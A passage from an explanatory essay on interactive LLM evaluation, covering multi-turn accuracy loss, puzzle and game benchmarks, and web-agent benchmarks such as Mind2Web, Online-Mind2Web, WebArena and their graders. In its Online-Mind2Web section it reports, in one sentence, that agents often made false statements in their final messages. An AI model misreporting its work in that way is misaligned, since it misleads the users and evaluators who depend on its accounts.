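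Liu and colleagues also argue that larger or better-trained models cannot close the gap, because the user has left out information that no model can recover. I don't think this follows, at least for these tasks, because the user has supplied every piece by the last message. The mediator is also a language model and works from the same transcript as the model that failed, so if it can turn that transcript into a usable request, the information was there. Training also seems to help. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B to hold off answering in the early messages and, at the end, to answer as it would have if given the whole task at once. Its accuracy on tasks given in pieces rose from 44.7% to 71.7%.

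Newer models still have the problem, though less severely. Laban's team repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward and found a 33% drop, compared with 39% before, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. Laban suspects that users who change their minds would cause steeper drops. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested this with simulated users who revise their requests and found relative drops of up to about 30%. In software repair, several agents, including GPT-5.1, used up their budget of 100 tool calls.

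*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) compared five models and found that their ranking on whole tasks did not match their ranking by how much each lost in conversation. The losses also depended on the combination of model and task. One-round results may therefore not rank models correctly for conversations, as they would if every model lost the same share of its score.

### Questioning a judge

In these conversations the model gets every piece sooner or later, whatever it asks. Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Benchmarks*, make it do the asking. One of their tests uses situation puzzles, short stories that seem to make no sense until you know the explanation. In a well-known example, a man asks a barman for water, the barman points a gun at him, and the man says thank you and leaves. (He had hiccups.)

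Yue and colleagues collected 46 such puzzles and gave each of six models 20 rounds, in each of which it could ask a question or propose an explanation. A judge, the language model Grok-4.1-fast, had the solution and answered questions with "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant". When the models had to explain the stories straight away, they all scored zero, so a one-round test would not have distinguished them. With 20 rounds, Gemini-3-flash solved 14 of the 46, GPT-5-mini eight and Qwen3-max two.

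More rounds helped some models much more than others. Gemini-3-flash went from 17.4% with five rounds to 30.4% with 20, while Qwen3-max and Kimi-k2 stayed low however many rounds they had. Three of the six models, including the two that solved the most puzzles, are small, fast versions in their families, so the scores are weak evidence of how the strongest models of 2026 would perform.

In another test, a model must rebuild a web page that it cannot see. It starts with a vague description, writes a draft, and may ask one yes-or-no question per round about how the draft differs from the target. All six models scored higher after 20 rounds than after one, but the largest gain, by Grok-4.1-fast, was only from 53.2 to 57.1. Changing the model that describes the page and judges the drafts had a much larger effect. Grok's score fell from 57.2 to 31.3 when Gemini 2.5 Flash took that role. The order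 of the models stayed broadly the same, but the scores are hard to interpret without knowing which model judged the drafts.

### Games with a hidden state

A program that answers by fixed rules avoids this problem. *MTR-Bench* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2025) has 40 games of this kind, with 3,600 instances at three levels of difficulty and a limit of 15 turns. In "Find the Impostors", the model names three players at a time and is told whether most of them are impostors, until it can work out everyone's role. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3-mini, won 56% of the easy games, 42% of the medium ones and 31% of the hard ones.

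Training that helps with one-round problems did not always help in these games. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning won 21% of the easy games, compared with 30% for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size and 49% for DeepSeek-R1. Li and colleagues note that models trained this way excel at mathematics and code.

The largest collection is in *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026), which presents 474 games, each at five levels of difficulty, for 2,370 in all. The simplest is a small version of the guessing game above, with a hidden number from 1 to 4 and questions such as whether it is odd or greater than 2. Language models drafted more than 2,000 candidate games, and Fan and colleagues discarded those that were too easy or too hard for GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Middling scores are therefore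 partly a result of this selection.

Seven models won between 43.7% and 74.2% of the games. Gemini 3.1 Pro won the most and averaged 6.8 turns per win. Claude 4.5 won 73.6% but averaged 12.9 turns. GPT-5.4 solved 91 of 100 picture mazes in the one-round test described earlier but won 49.2% of these games, fewer than the older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash (65.5%). The maze test and the games may have used different reasoning settings.

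Fan and colleagues also tested four of the models on two variants of the game. In one, the program gives the model all the permitted questions and their answers at once, which turns the game into a one-round problem. In the other, the program gives a false answer to the model's second question and corrects it on the next turn.

| Model | Model asks its own questions | All answers supplied at once | One answer corrected |
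|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% | 70.8% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 54.8% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 45.5% | 42.5% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-max | 43.7% | 46.3% | 36.0% |

The middle column surprised me because having all the answers made two models slightly better and two slightly worse. It should have helped a lot if models mainly struggled to choose good questions. So in these games most failures seem to come from reasoning badly about the evidence, which a one-round test can also measure. Alternatively, the full list may help by sparing models the choice and hurt by burying the useful answers among useless ones, with the two effects roughly canceling out. The result also may not carry over to situation puzzles, where a model can ask anything and has to think of the right question first.

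Correcting an answer lowered scores more, by 5 points for DeepSeek and up to 17 for Gemini. Going back to the range from 501 to 750 in the guessing game requires the same kind of correction, but a one-round question with fixed facts never requires it.

Some losses have little to do with reasoning. A reply that the program cannot parse ends the game immediately, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 316 such replies. If that count covers all 2,370 games, format errors account for about half of its failures.

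### When feedback repairs a failure

Information that arrives during a task can also raise a model's score, in which case the one-round result was too low. Yue and colleagues gave six models 52 difficult mathematics problems and let them ask a judge that had the reference solution whether particular steps were right. Grok-4.1-fast solved 76.9% this way. Without the judge, each model made between one and eight independent attempts, as many as fitted into about the same number of tokens, and scored roughly 20% to 50% lower.

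That comparison favors interaction because the token count excludes the judge's tokens, and Grok's budget allowed only one unaided attempt, compared with up to 20 rounds of reliable verdicts with interaction. Some of the gain must come from the information in the judge's verdicts.

Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues, in *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, a paper from the AAAI 2026 conference, studied feedback on 55 programming tasks. Each task has a list of requirements, some of which depend on others. For example, a program has to load a set of tweets before it can clean them, and clean them before it can train a classifier on them. After a model's first attempt, an "interviewer" model, which has a reference solution, gives it hints about the requirements it missed, and the model revises its program. With GPT-4.1-mini as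 the interviewer, the average share of requirements met changed as follows:

| Model | Unaided | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 50.6% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.8% | 54.0% |
| o3-mini | 55.8% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.5% | 6.6% |

Rontogiannis and colleagues conclude that one-round tests severely underestimate what models can do. Their figures support this for o4-mini and GPT-4o-mini, which gained 7 or 8 points with hints, but two of the five models did worse with them. GPT-3.5 often failed to reproduce its whole program when revising it. The hints also changed the ranking, moving o4-mini from third to first and GPT-4.1-mini from second to fourth. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave the hints, most models gained very little.

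The hints helped most with finding data and setting up the software environment. One specified which dataset to load, its name and the function to load it with. A model may be able to write the rest of the program but not know where a recent dataset is kept, and in a one-round test that counts as a failure to program. But a hint this specific supplies part of the solution, and a user who had never solved the task would struggle to give it.

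## Mind2Web: predicting the next action on recorded web pages

Mind2Web is one of the best-known tests for web agents, which carry out tasks on websites. Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) built it to cover the web more broadly than earlier datasets, which mostly used a few sites or simplified copies. They chose 137 websites popular in the United States, from 31 domains within travel, shopping, entertainment, services and information. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to think up realistic tasks and demonstrate them. After discarding 61 tasks, they had 2,350, averaging 7.3 actions each.

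Workers operated the websites through a recording tool. When a worker clicked on an element such as a button or text box, the tool blocked the click, prompted the worker to choose an operation and then carried it out. It also saved the pages along the way. For actions that would affect other people, such as posting a comment, workers could have the tool record the click without executing it. Workers closed pop-up windows beforehand and the researchers removed stray actions afterwards, so each recording contains one clean sequence of actions for the task.

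### One step of a task

One task is to find a minivan in Brooklyn from April 5th to April 8th for a 22-year-old renter. At the third step, the model receives this instruction, the saved page of a car-rental site and the two previous actions, typing "Brooklyn" into the location box and clicking on "Brooklyn, NY, US". It must choose the next element and whether to click on it, type text into it or select an option from its menu. The right answer is to click on the pick-up date.

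The saved pages have 1,135 elements on average, too many to feed to a language model cheaply in 2023. Deng and colleagues therefore had a small model rank the elements and keep the top 50. A larger model then chose from these in groups of five, with "None of the above" as an extra option, and its picks went into new groups until only one was left. In the minivan example, this gives a multiple-choice question much like those in MMLU, with options that include a "Buy A Car" menu, a link to a fleet management service and the pick-up date.

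On its best test set, the ranking model included the right element in its top 50 for 88.9% of steps. The larger model could not succeed at the other steps. Even at 88.9%, if misses were independent, the right element would be in the top 50 at every step for only 44% of seven-step tasks.

### The four scores

Element accuracy is the share of steps at which the model picks the right element. Some elements do the same thing, such as a button and the text inside it, so the grader accepts either.

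The operation score compares the words of the predicted operation with those of the recorded one. If $P$ is the share of predicted words that match and $R$ is the share of recorded words that the model reproduced, the score for the step is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A click includes no text to type or select, so it scores either 1 or 0. A step succeeds only if both the selected element and the predicted operation are correct, and a task succeeds only if every step succeeds.

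Here is an invented five-step version of the minivan task:

| Recorded action | Model's prediction | Element | Operation score | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type "Brooklyn" in the location box | The same | Right | 1 | Success |
| Click on "Brooklyn, NY, US" | The same | Right | 1 | Success |
| Click on the pick-up date | Click on the return date | Wrong | 1 | Failure |
| Select "22" in the age menu | Select "25" in the age menu | Right | 0.5 | Failure |
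| Click on "Search" | The same | Right | 1 | Success |

The model's element accuracy is 80%, its operation score is 90%, its step success is 60% and its task success is zero. The third step gets full marks for the operation because the model correctly predicted a click, even though it chose the wrong button. In the fourth step, "select" matches but the age does not, so $P$ and $R$ are both one half.

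If the model clicks on the wrong date, Mind2Web still starts the fourth step from the human's saved page and list of past actions, as if the model had clicked on the right one. In a real browser, the agent would have the wrong box open and would have to notice and go back.

### The first results

Deng and colleagues trained several sizes of Google's Flan-T5 language model on 1,009 of the tasks. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only three solved examples in the prompt. The table lists step success first, then task success.

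| Model | New tasks on familiar websites | New websites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | 52.0% / 5.2% | 38.9% / 5.1% | 39.6% / 2.9% |
| GPT-4 | 36.2% / 2.0% | 30.1% / 2.0% | 26.4% / 2.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.4% / 0.8% | 16.2% / 0.6% | 18.6% / 1.0% |

Flan-T5-XL got about half of the steps right on familiar websites but completed only 13 of the 252 tasks. GPT-4's score of 2.0% represents one completed task, because Deng and colleagues could afford to run it on only 50 tasks in each setting. Under the compounding formula $p^n$, an agent with 52% step accuracy would complete a task of average length 0.8% of the time. The actual rate is about six times higher, probably because tasks vary in length and difficulty and most of the successes come from the short, easy ones.

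Flan-T5-XL did about as well on new domains as on new websites within familiar domains. Deng and colleagues took this as a sign that unfamiliar page designs are the main obstacle, since tasks in different domains often need similar operations. GPT-3.5 often chose "None of the above" on the grounds that the task could not be finished on the current page, which was usually true but irrelevant to choosing the next step.

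These models are now several generations old, so the scores say nothing about current agents.

### Why Mind2Web is not interactive

Each step in Mind2Web is a separate question that includes the correct history of earlier steps, so a tester could ask a task's questions in any order, or all at once, without changing the scores. Mind2Web does not meet Xuan and colleagues' condition that a system's actions must affect what it sees next, so it is a one-round benchmark with several questions per task.

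Many papers list Mind2Web as interactive, although the model being tested only gets a record of someone else's session. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it under "web environments" with WebArena, whose sites do respond to the agent, and *LifeMem* (2026) describes it as a test of "interactive page manipulation". The mistake is understandable because workers made the recordings on live sites that responded to their actions.

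*WebRetriever* (2026) sorts web benchmarks into "offline" and "online" and puts both Mind2Web and WebArena in the offline group. These terms separate tests on the live web from the rest, but they don't help much here because they don't distinguish pages that respond to an agent's actions from pages that don't.

Recorded pages can make a model look worse than it is. If a model sets the dates before the location, which works equally well on the rental site, its first action differs from the recorded one and it fails the task. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this problem. *ScribeAgent* (2024) reports that accepting equivalent elements solves only part of it, because the grader still rejected some elements that did the same thing as the recorded one. ScribeAgent's model also clicked on text boxes before typing in them, a step the recordings omit.

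Step success can also be too high, because a mistake on one step doesn't affect the next. Task success avoids this problem. A model that gets every step right would have produced the same history it was given, so its actions would have worked on the real site at the time, barring pop-ups. Task success on Mind2Web is therefore best read as a rough lower bound on what a model could do on the real sites in 2023. Neither score measures how well an agent explores an unfamiliar site or recovers from mistakes.

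### Online-Mind2Web

Deng and colleagues suggested testing on live websites as a promising next step, and two of them later helped build such a test. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) first reports a check of 650 of the original tasks. Less than two years after the dataset's release, 47% of them were impossible to carry out or had an outdated recorded route.

Xue and colleagues' new benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Of these tasks, 167 come unchanged from Mind2Web, 75 are new, and the rest are rewritten or come from another live version of the dataset. They left out ambiguous tasks and websites that block automated visitors. They call a task easy if a human needed at most five steps, medium for six to ten, and hard for eleven or more. Agents start on a given website and may not use Google Search, so that every agent is tested on the same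 site.

Without a recorded route to compare against, a grader has to judge the whole trajectory. At least two people labelled each one. Xue and colleagues also built WebJudge, which does the job with a language model in three stages:

1. It lists the requirements stated in the task, such as a location and a minimum rating.
2. It rates each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and keeps those rated 3 or higher.
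3. It decides between success and failure from the requirements, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions.

WebJudge ignores the agent's final message because agents often made false statements in it. Its rules are strict. For example, an agent fails if the task asks for items under $50 and it sets the filter to under $25.

With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, WebJudge agreed with the human verdict in 85.7% of cases. The success rates it measured for agents were closer to the human ones than this suggests, because its errors partly cancelled out. For OpenAI's browser agent Operator, WebJudge measured a success rate of 58.3% and humans measured 61.3%. Across the 300 tasks, WebJudge failed 29 attempts that humans had passed and passed 20 that humans had failed.

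The "illusion" in the paper's title refers mainly to high scores on WebVoyager, an earlier benchmark on 15 live websites. The developers of Operator and of Browser Use, an open-source agent, had reported scores near 90% on it. On Online-Mind2Web, human graders gave Operator 61.3% and Browser Use 30.0%. Claude Computer Use 3.7 scored 56.3%, and the other three agents scored about 30%, including SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024 that slightly outscored Browser Use.

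Xue and colleagues blame the gap on WebVoyager's easy tasks and unreliable automatic grader. To test whether the tasks were easy, they wrote a simple agent that typed one query into Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there. It solved 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks but only 22 of 100 from Online-Mind2Web, and just one of the 33 hard ones. This is good evidence that many WebVoyager tasks barely required an agent to use a website. The comparison between agents is uneven, because the three open-source ones had to stop after 25 steps while Operator's trajectories often ran to more than 100 screenshots.

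Operator's persistence seems to have been part of its advantage. On tasks it completed, it took 2.6 times as many steps as a human, and it regularly rechecked the requirements and corrected filters it had missed. On recorded pages, each extra step would have been a mismatch with the demonstration, so Operator, the best agent in the live test, could easily have done badly in the recorded one.

### Current scores on the live version

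Scores have risen a lot since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the model scored 92.8% using only screenshots. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a page that tracks published results and was current to April 2026, ranks a newer system from Browser Use first with 97.0%. The two developers used different judges, so these scores do not show which system is better.

The same model can also get very different scores. Steel.dev lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.5% in a harness called Agent Browser Protocol. In December 2026, the research institute Ai2 released MolmoWeb 2, an open 27-billion-parameter web agent (*Introducing MolmoWeb 2*, 2026). It scored 75.3% with GPT-6 Luna as the judge, compared with 65.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Le Fil IA's *MolmoWeb 2* (2026). The 25-point difference between the two Claude scores must come from the harness, the judge or changes in the websites,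 but these effects can't be separated from the scores alone.

Other results give an idea of how much the judge and the harness can matter:

| Agent or model | One score | Another score | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator, from the company Yutori | 78.7% | 64.7% | Human graders, then WebJudge |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% | Human graders, then WebJudge |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 32.0% | SeeAct as harness, then Browser Use |

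The GPT-5 figures come from researchers at Princeton, who ran the agents and published the results on the *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard. WebJudge scored Navigator 14 points lower than humans did but scored Claude 4.5 four points higher, so no fixed correction would make automatic and human scores comparable. The best agents now score well above the 61% of 2025, but a gap of a few points between two of them means little unless the same judge scored both.

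Agents still fail more often on harder tasks. *Avenir-Web* (2026) describes an open-source agent, running on Gemini 3 Pro, that completed 74.1% of the easy tasks, 54.6% of the medium ones and 30.3% of the hard ones.

### What live websites cost

The main drawback of live websites is that nobody can repeat a run exactly. Shops run out of stock, prices change and companies redesign their pages, so agents tested a month apart may face different versions of the same site. When a task stops working, Xue and colleagues replace it with a new one of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but scores from 2025 and 2026 may be based on partly different tasks. The saved pages in Mind2Web are the same for every model, so a new model's score is directly comparable with one from 2023.

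Grading is also more expensive on live websites. The OSU NLP Group at Ohio State University, which maintains Online-Mind2Web, keeps separate leaderboards for human and automatic grading and has outsourced the human grading. Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* lists a price of $3,500 for human grading of all 300 trajectories, while a program can check answers on the recorded pages at almost no cost. WebArena avoids changes to live websites by running working copies, but these take so much work to build that it covers only a handful of sites.

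## WebArena: completing tasks on working copies of websites

WebArena runs its websites on the tester's own computers, so the pages stay the same between runs and an agent can buy, post and delete things without affecting anyone. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (*WebArena*, 2023) chose which kinds of site to copy by going through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories and picking the four most common. They set up one of each using open-source software and filled it with data from real sites: a shop with about 90,000 products, a forum modelled on Reddit with 127,390 posts, a copy of GitLab (where programmers store and review code) with 300 projects, and a management system where a shop owner edits products and reviews. They added a map of the northeastern United States, an offline Wikipedia, a calculator and a scratchpad.

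The agent starts logged in as a user with a history. The shopper, for example, has placed more than 35 orders over two years, so the agent can look through them to find when the user last bought shampoo. Nobody else uses the sites during a run, and the same action in the same state always has the same result, but the agent still can't observe the full state of the environment.

The 812 tasks come from 241 templates, each with a few variables to fill in. Tasks from the same template can differ a lot in difficulty. For example, one GitLab task asks for a fork (a copy of one's own) of a single project, while another asks for forks of all of Facebook's projects. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop does not list, and the correct response is "N/A". The published success rates imply that there are about 36 of these.

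At each step the agent gets the page's address, the list of open tabs and the current page. Testers can supply the page as code, as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree, which is a compact list of the page's elements with their roles and text. The agent can click, hover, type, press keys, scroll, manage tabs, go back or forward, and jump to an address. Every element has a number, so the agent can press "Add to Cart" by writing "click [1582]". In the original experiments, a run ended after 30 steps, or earlier if the agent repeated an action more than three times on the same page or produced three invalid actions in a row.

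### One task from instruction to verdict

One instruction is to post a question asking "whether I need a car in NYC". The instruction doesn't name a site or a section, so the agent first has to work out that the question belongs in the forum's New York section. It could open the list of sections, choose New York, open the submission form, type the question and submit it, or it could open the form first and pick the section there. If it starts in the wrong section and turns back, it loses only a few actions.

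When the agent stops, a program finds the newest post on the forum and checks that its address contains "/f/nyc" and its text contains "a car in NYC". Both routes pass because the program doesn't check the agent's clicks. On Mind2Web's recorded pages, at least one route would have failed.

The text check is rather crude. A post asking whether to sell a car in NYC would pass, while "Do I need a car in New York City?" would fail. Other tasks use other checks:

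| What the grader checks | Task | When the agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | Name the customer with the most cancellations | The answer is "Samantha Jones" and nothing more |
| Parts of the answer | Find the name and email address that go with a phone number | The answer contains both |
| Meaning of the answer | Compare walking and driving times between two places | GPT-4 judges that the answer gives 2h58min for walking and 21 minutes for driving |
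| Address | Show the code changes waiting for the user's review | The agent ends on GitLab's list, filtered to that user |
| State of the site | Post the question about the car | The newest post is in the right section and contains the right words |

### From 14% to the human baseline

The best agent in the original experiments used GPT-4 and completed 14.4% of the tasks. An earlier prompt told it to stop if it believed a task was impossible, and it gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks. Removing that instruction raised its completion rate from 11.7% to 14.4%, but the share of impossible tasks it recognised fell from 78% to 44%.

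Scores rose quickly after that. The "human subset" in the table is the part of the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues also gave to people.

| Agent | Year | All tasks | Human subset | Site-specific hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 agent | 2023 | 14.4% | – | No |
| SteP | 2024 | 33.5% | 40.8% | Yes |
| OpenAI's Operator | 2025 | 58.1% | – | Yes |
| IBM's CUGA | 2025 | 61.7% | 64.3% | Yes |
| OpAgent | 2026 | 71.6% | 74.9% | Yes |
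| cotomi Act | 2026 | 75.7% | 80.4% | No |
| Five graduate students | 2023 | – | 78.2% | No |

Better models account for only part of the rise in WebArena scores. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, GPT-4o scores from 13.1% to 54.6% depending on the harness. *WebChallenger* (2026) describes a harness that reaches 56.3% with open models and no extra training.

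*OpAgent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the work among four modules. A planner decides what to do next, a grounder turns that into a click at a point on the screen, a reflector compares the page before and after and keeps notes, and a summarizer writes the final answer. A fine-tuned Qwen model runs the grounder, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro runs the other three. The paper also reports a single model trained by trial and error, which scored 38.1%, up from 27.4% before training. These two scores aren't directly comparable with the others because they are based on five attempts per task and the training used the benchmark's own instructions (without the answers).

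cotomi Act is a browser agent from the Japanese company NEC. Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues (2026), in *cotomi Act*, put most of their effort into what the model reads. After each action, the harness describes in words what has changed on the page, for instance that a "Submit" button has appeared. In a test with Google's open model Gemma 4 31B on 82 tasks, adding these descriptions to the full page raised the success rate from 40.6% to 53.3%. The harness also keeps the descriptions in place of old pages, which cut the input per step from 23,900 tokens to 6,300 with about the same accuracy. Actions are coarse, so one command can scroll straight to an element. In the version that scored 80.4%, the model proposes several actions at each step, usually no more than five, and the harness carries out the most common one. It can also split a task with independent parts among several copies of the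 agent. Without these last two features the score was 76.5%, a difference of seven tasks.

Steel.dev also lists WebTactix, an agent built on DeepSeek-V3.2, at 74.3% in February 2026. That figure excludes 13 of the 812 tasks, and the score over all 812 is 73.2%.

### What site-specific hints add

Most of the high-scoring agents in the table had prompts that explained the particular sites, such as where a menu is or which report to open. For OpAgent, people wrote a set of tips for each site. *Surfer 2* (2025) used lighter guidance, adding short prompts for each category of site that were loosely modelled on OpenAI's. cotomi Act received only clarifications about the answer format.

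Hints of this kind give an agent information it is meant to find for itself, such as where the shop keeps its sales reports. Because WebArena has only a handful of sites, a developer can learn them all. The score is then a weaker measure of how the agent would do on an unfamiliar site.

Guo and colleagues do not report OpAgent's score without the hints, so it is hard to tell how many points they add. In a related experiment, described in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 written procedures for tasks in a 165-task selection from WebArena. To find the three best-selling products of January 2023, for example, the procedure was to open the bestsellers report, set the period to "Month", enter the dates, run the report and check that it has three rows. With a budget of 25 steps, GPT-5.5 completed 63 tasks with the procedures and 57 without.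 With the procedures, 20 tasks went from failure to success and 14 from success to failure, a difference well within chance ($p = 0.39$). The procedures may matter more in a better harness, since GPT-5.5 completed fewer than 40% of the tasks in this one. cotomi Act's score shows that an agent can get past 75% without being told how the sites work.

### Why 78% is a weak ceiling

Zhou and colleagues gave five computer science students one task from each of 170 templates. The students completed 133 of the 170 tasks (78.24%) and took 110 seconds per task on average. Oyamada and colleagues tested cotomi Act on 179 tasks that they identify as the human subset, and it completed 144 (80.4%). The two sets are therefore not quite identical. With so few tasks, cotomi Act's lead of about two points is too small to mean much, so it is safer to call the result a tie.

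Grading also differed. Oyamada and colleagues had three people check every automatic verdict and correct both wrong passes and wrong failures, while *Surfer 2* used a majority vote of five copies of GPT-4.1 for answers that needed judgement. These differences can explain part of the gap between two agents' WebArena scores.

Careful people could score well above the students' 78%. Half of the students' failures came from misreading the request, giving an incomplete answer or not finishing a form. One student gave a travel distance when the task asked for a travel time. Without those mistakes, the students would have scored about 89%. But Zhou and colleagues point out that many tasks need specialist knowledge, and an average web user may not know what a merge request (a proposed change to a project's code) is. The 78% is therefore the score of computer science students working quickly, and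 other people could do better or worse.

About 20% of WebArena tasks also have ambiguous instructions or annotation errors, according to earlier reviews cited in *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). One task asks the agent to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under 20 dollars. The answer key marks this as impossible because the shop can't sort by rating and the category has too many products. An agent that found and bought a product with a 100% rating was therefore marked as failing. Even a perfect agent would score well below 100% with the original grader.

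### WebArena Verified

*WebArena Verified*, a revision by the software company ServiceNow, uses the same sites but corrects the grading. Its developers audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and fixed checks that did not match the request. They replaced keyword matching with comparisons suited to the type of answer, so the same date written in two ways can count as a match. For tasks that involve changing something on a site, the grader checks the site's stored data. Agents must return answers in a fixed format with a status code. In the developers' tests, which used one agent, these changes cut the number of successes wrongly marked as failures by about 11%.

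*WebArena Verified* also removed the language model from the grading, so the same run always gets the same verdict. According to ServiceNow's project page, testers can grade a run afterwards from a recording of its network traffic, without running the websites. Testers who want to run fewer tasks can use a selection of hard ones, which had 137 tasks in the paper's abstract and has 258 on the project page.

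Under the stricter checks, some ways of reaching the right outcome no longer count. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tests Baya, an agent that can send requests directly to a site's programming interface instead of clicking through its pages. Baya can create the requested forum post and still fail, because the grader checks for a particular browser request that isn't there. For many tasks, Baya's developers had to return to the original outcome checks while keeping the revised instructions. They limited their main comparison to 581 single-site tasks.

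Scores on the revised version are not comparable with the older ones. In October 2026, *Web$hell* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reported a score of 67.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna with the paper's new interface for reading and operating web pages.

### Harder successors

Miyai and colleagues built WebChoreArena on four of WebArena's sites, leaving out the map, and wrote 532 new tasks from 117 templates. The tasks are mostly tedious. One is to find the total number of comments on the top 40 posts in a forum, and another is to read pricing rules on one page and apply them to an order on a different page. The instructions also specify the format of the answer, for instance that the agent should give only the answer.

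GPT-4o, which reached 42.8% on WebArena, scored at most 6.8% on these tasks, and GPT-5 stayed below 50%. Some of this difficulty arises because Miyai and colleagues tested early task ideas on a Claude-based agent and used its failures to refine the designs. The tasks mainly add the need to collect many facts without losing any and to calculate with them, so an agent with the right plan can still fail by miscounting the comments on one post.

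*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks across 20 applications modelled on services such as Slack, Spotify, Figma and Airbnb, and every task has its own template. In 79 of them, the agent needs information from an audio or video recording. WebArena-Pro's software resets each application before each task, whereas WebArena's testers have to restart its sites themselves, so changes made in one WebArena task, such as a new post or a deleted review, can carry over to the next.

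An earlier abstract of *WebArena-Pro*, for the ICML conference, reported a best score of 37.0%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. By November 2026 the best score was 62.3%, reached by both GPT-6.1 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness and Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code. The harness probably contributed a lot to this rise, as well as the model. In the November results, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30.3% in a simple harness and 48.0% in a coding harness called OpenCode, although its audio and video tools also differed between the two.

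Every agent did worse on tasks that involve more than one application. Codex completed 67.2% of the single-application tasks and 52.1% of the multi-application tasks, and Claude Code completed 65.7% and 55.2%. Here too, the remaining difficulty is partly due to selection, because Kerboua and colleagues discarded any task that a test agent solved on its first attempt.

WebArena-Pro also grades some of the agent's actions. In one task, the agent has to read a chat about a client meeting and record the new date in a file. Two criteria check that the file exists and that it says the meeting has moved to next Thursday. The other two require the agent to have viewed the chat and typed the file's name. The agent must meet all four. The first action criterion catches an agent that guessed the date. The second is harder to justify, because an agent could upload a finished file with the right name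 and contents without typing the name into the application. A language model makes the final decision on criteria like these and may pass such an agent anyway.

### What a WebArena score says about planning

Zhou and colleagues' checks can inspect any state a site passes through, but in their examples the checks inspect the last one. An agent that opens eight wrong pages before reaching the submission form gets the same full marks as one that goes straight there, if both submit the correct post within budget.

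Trial and error also works better on these sites than it would in many other places. More than a third of the published human sample consisted of requests for information, which leave the site unchanged. A wrong click in these tasks uses one step, and the agent can go back. Planning ahead matters more when an action is hard to undo, such as submitting an order or deleting reviews. A single success rate over all the tasks does not separate these two cases.

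Failures hide just as much. Gan and colleagues therefore split each task into $m$ subgoals and measured progress after every step $t$:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k(t)$$

Here $z_k(t)$ is 1 if the record shows that subgoal $k$ is met after step $t$, and 0 otherwise. The car question might split into opening the New York section, writing the question and submitting it. An agent that writes the question but never submits it reaches $P = 2/3$, but WebArena scores it 0, the same as an agent that never finds the forum. $P$ can also fall, for example when an agent overwrites a correct entry.

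In 102 failed runs by GPT-5.5, the reviewers often found agents scrolling repeatedly up and down, answering before they had finished looking, or leaving forms incomplete. Some agents made most of their progress in the first few actions and spent the rest of the run checking and searching again. Allowing more steps made little difference, as GPT-5.5 without written procedures completed 58 tasks with a limit of 15 steps and 57 with a limit of 25.

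## Measuring and raising the difficulty of an environment

When Wang and colleagues lengthened HORIZON's tasks, agents broke down much sooner on websites than in databases or operating systems. Adding steps therefore does not add a fixed amount of difficulty, so benchmark designers need another way to measure it, but no standard method exists. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, conclude that researchers have good ways to check whether an environment works correctly, but that methods for judging its complexity, diversity and realism remain under-researched.

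### Size and the Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a useful test case because anyone can work out all the common measures of difficulty for it. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

| Measure | Value for ten discs |
|---|---|
| Number of states | 59,049 |
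| Choices per step | 3 legal moves, or 2 when all the discs are on one peg |
| Shortest solution length | 1,023 moves |
| Nested decisions | 10 levels or none, depending on how one describes the solution |
| Hidden information | None |
| Chance that random play follows the shortest solution | About 1 in 10<sup>488</sup> |
| Human time | About 17 minutes at one move per second |

The number of states is $3^{10}$ because each disc can be on any of three pegs and the rules fix the order on each peg. The shortest solution follows from the fact that the largest disc can't move until the other nine are out of the way:

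$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1$$

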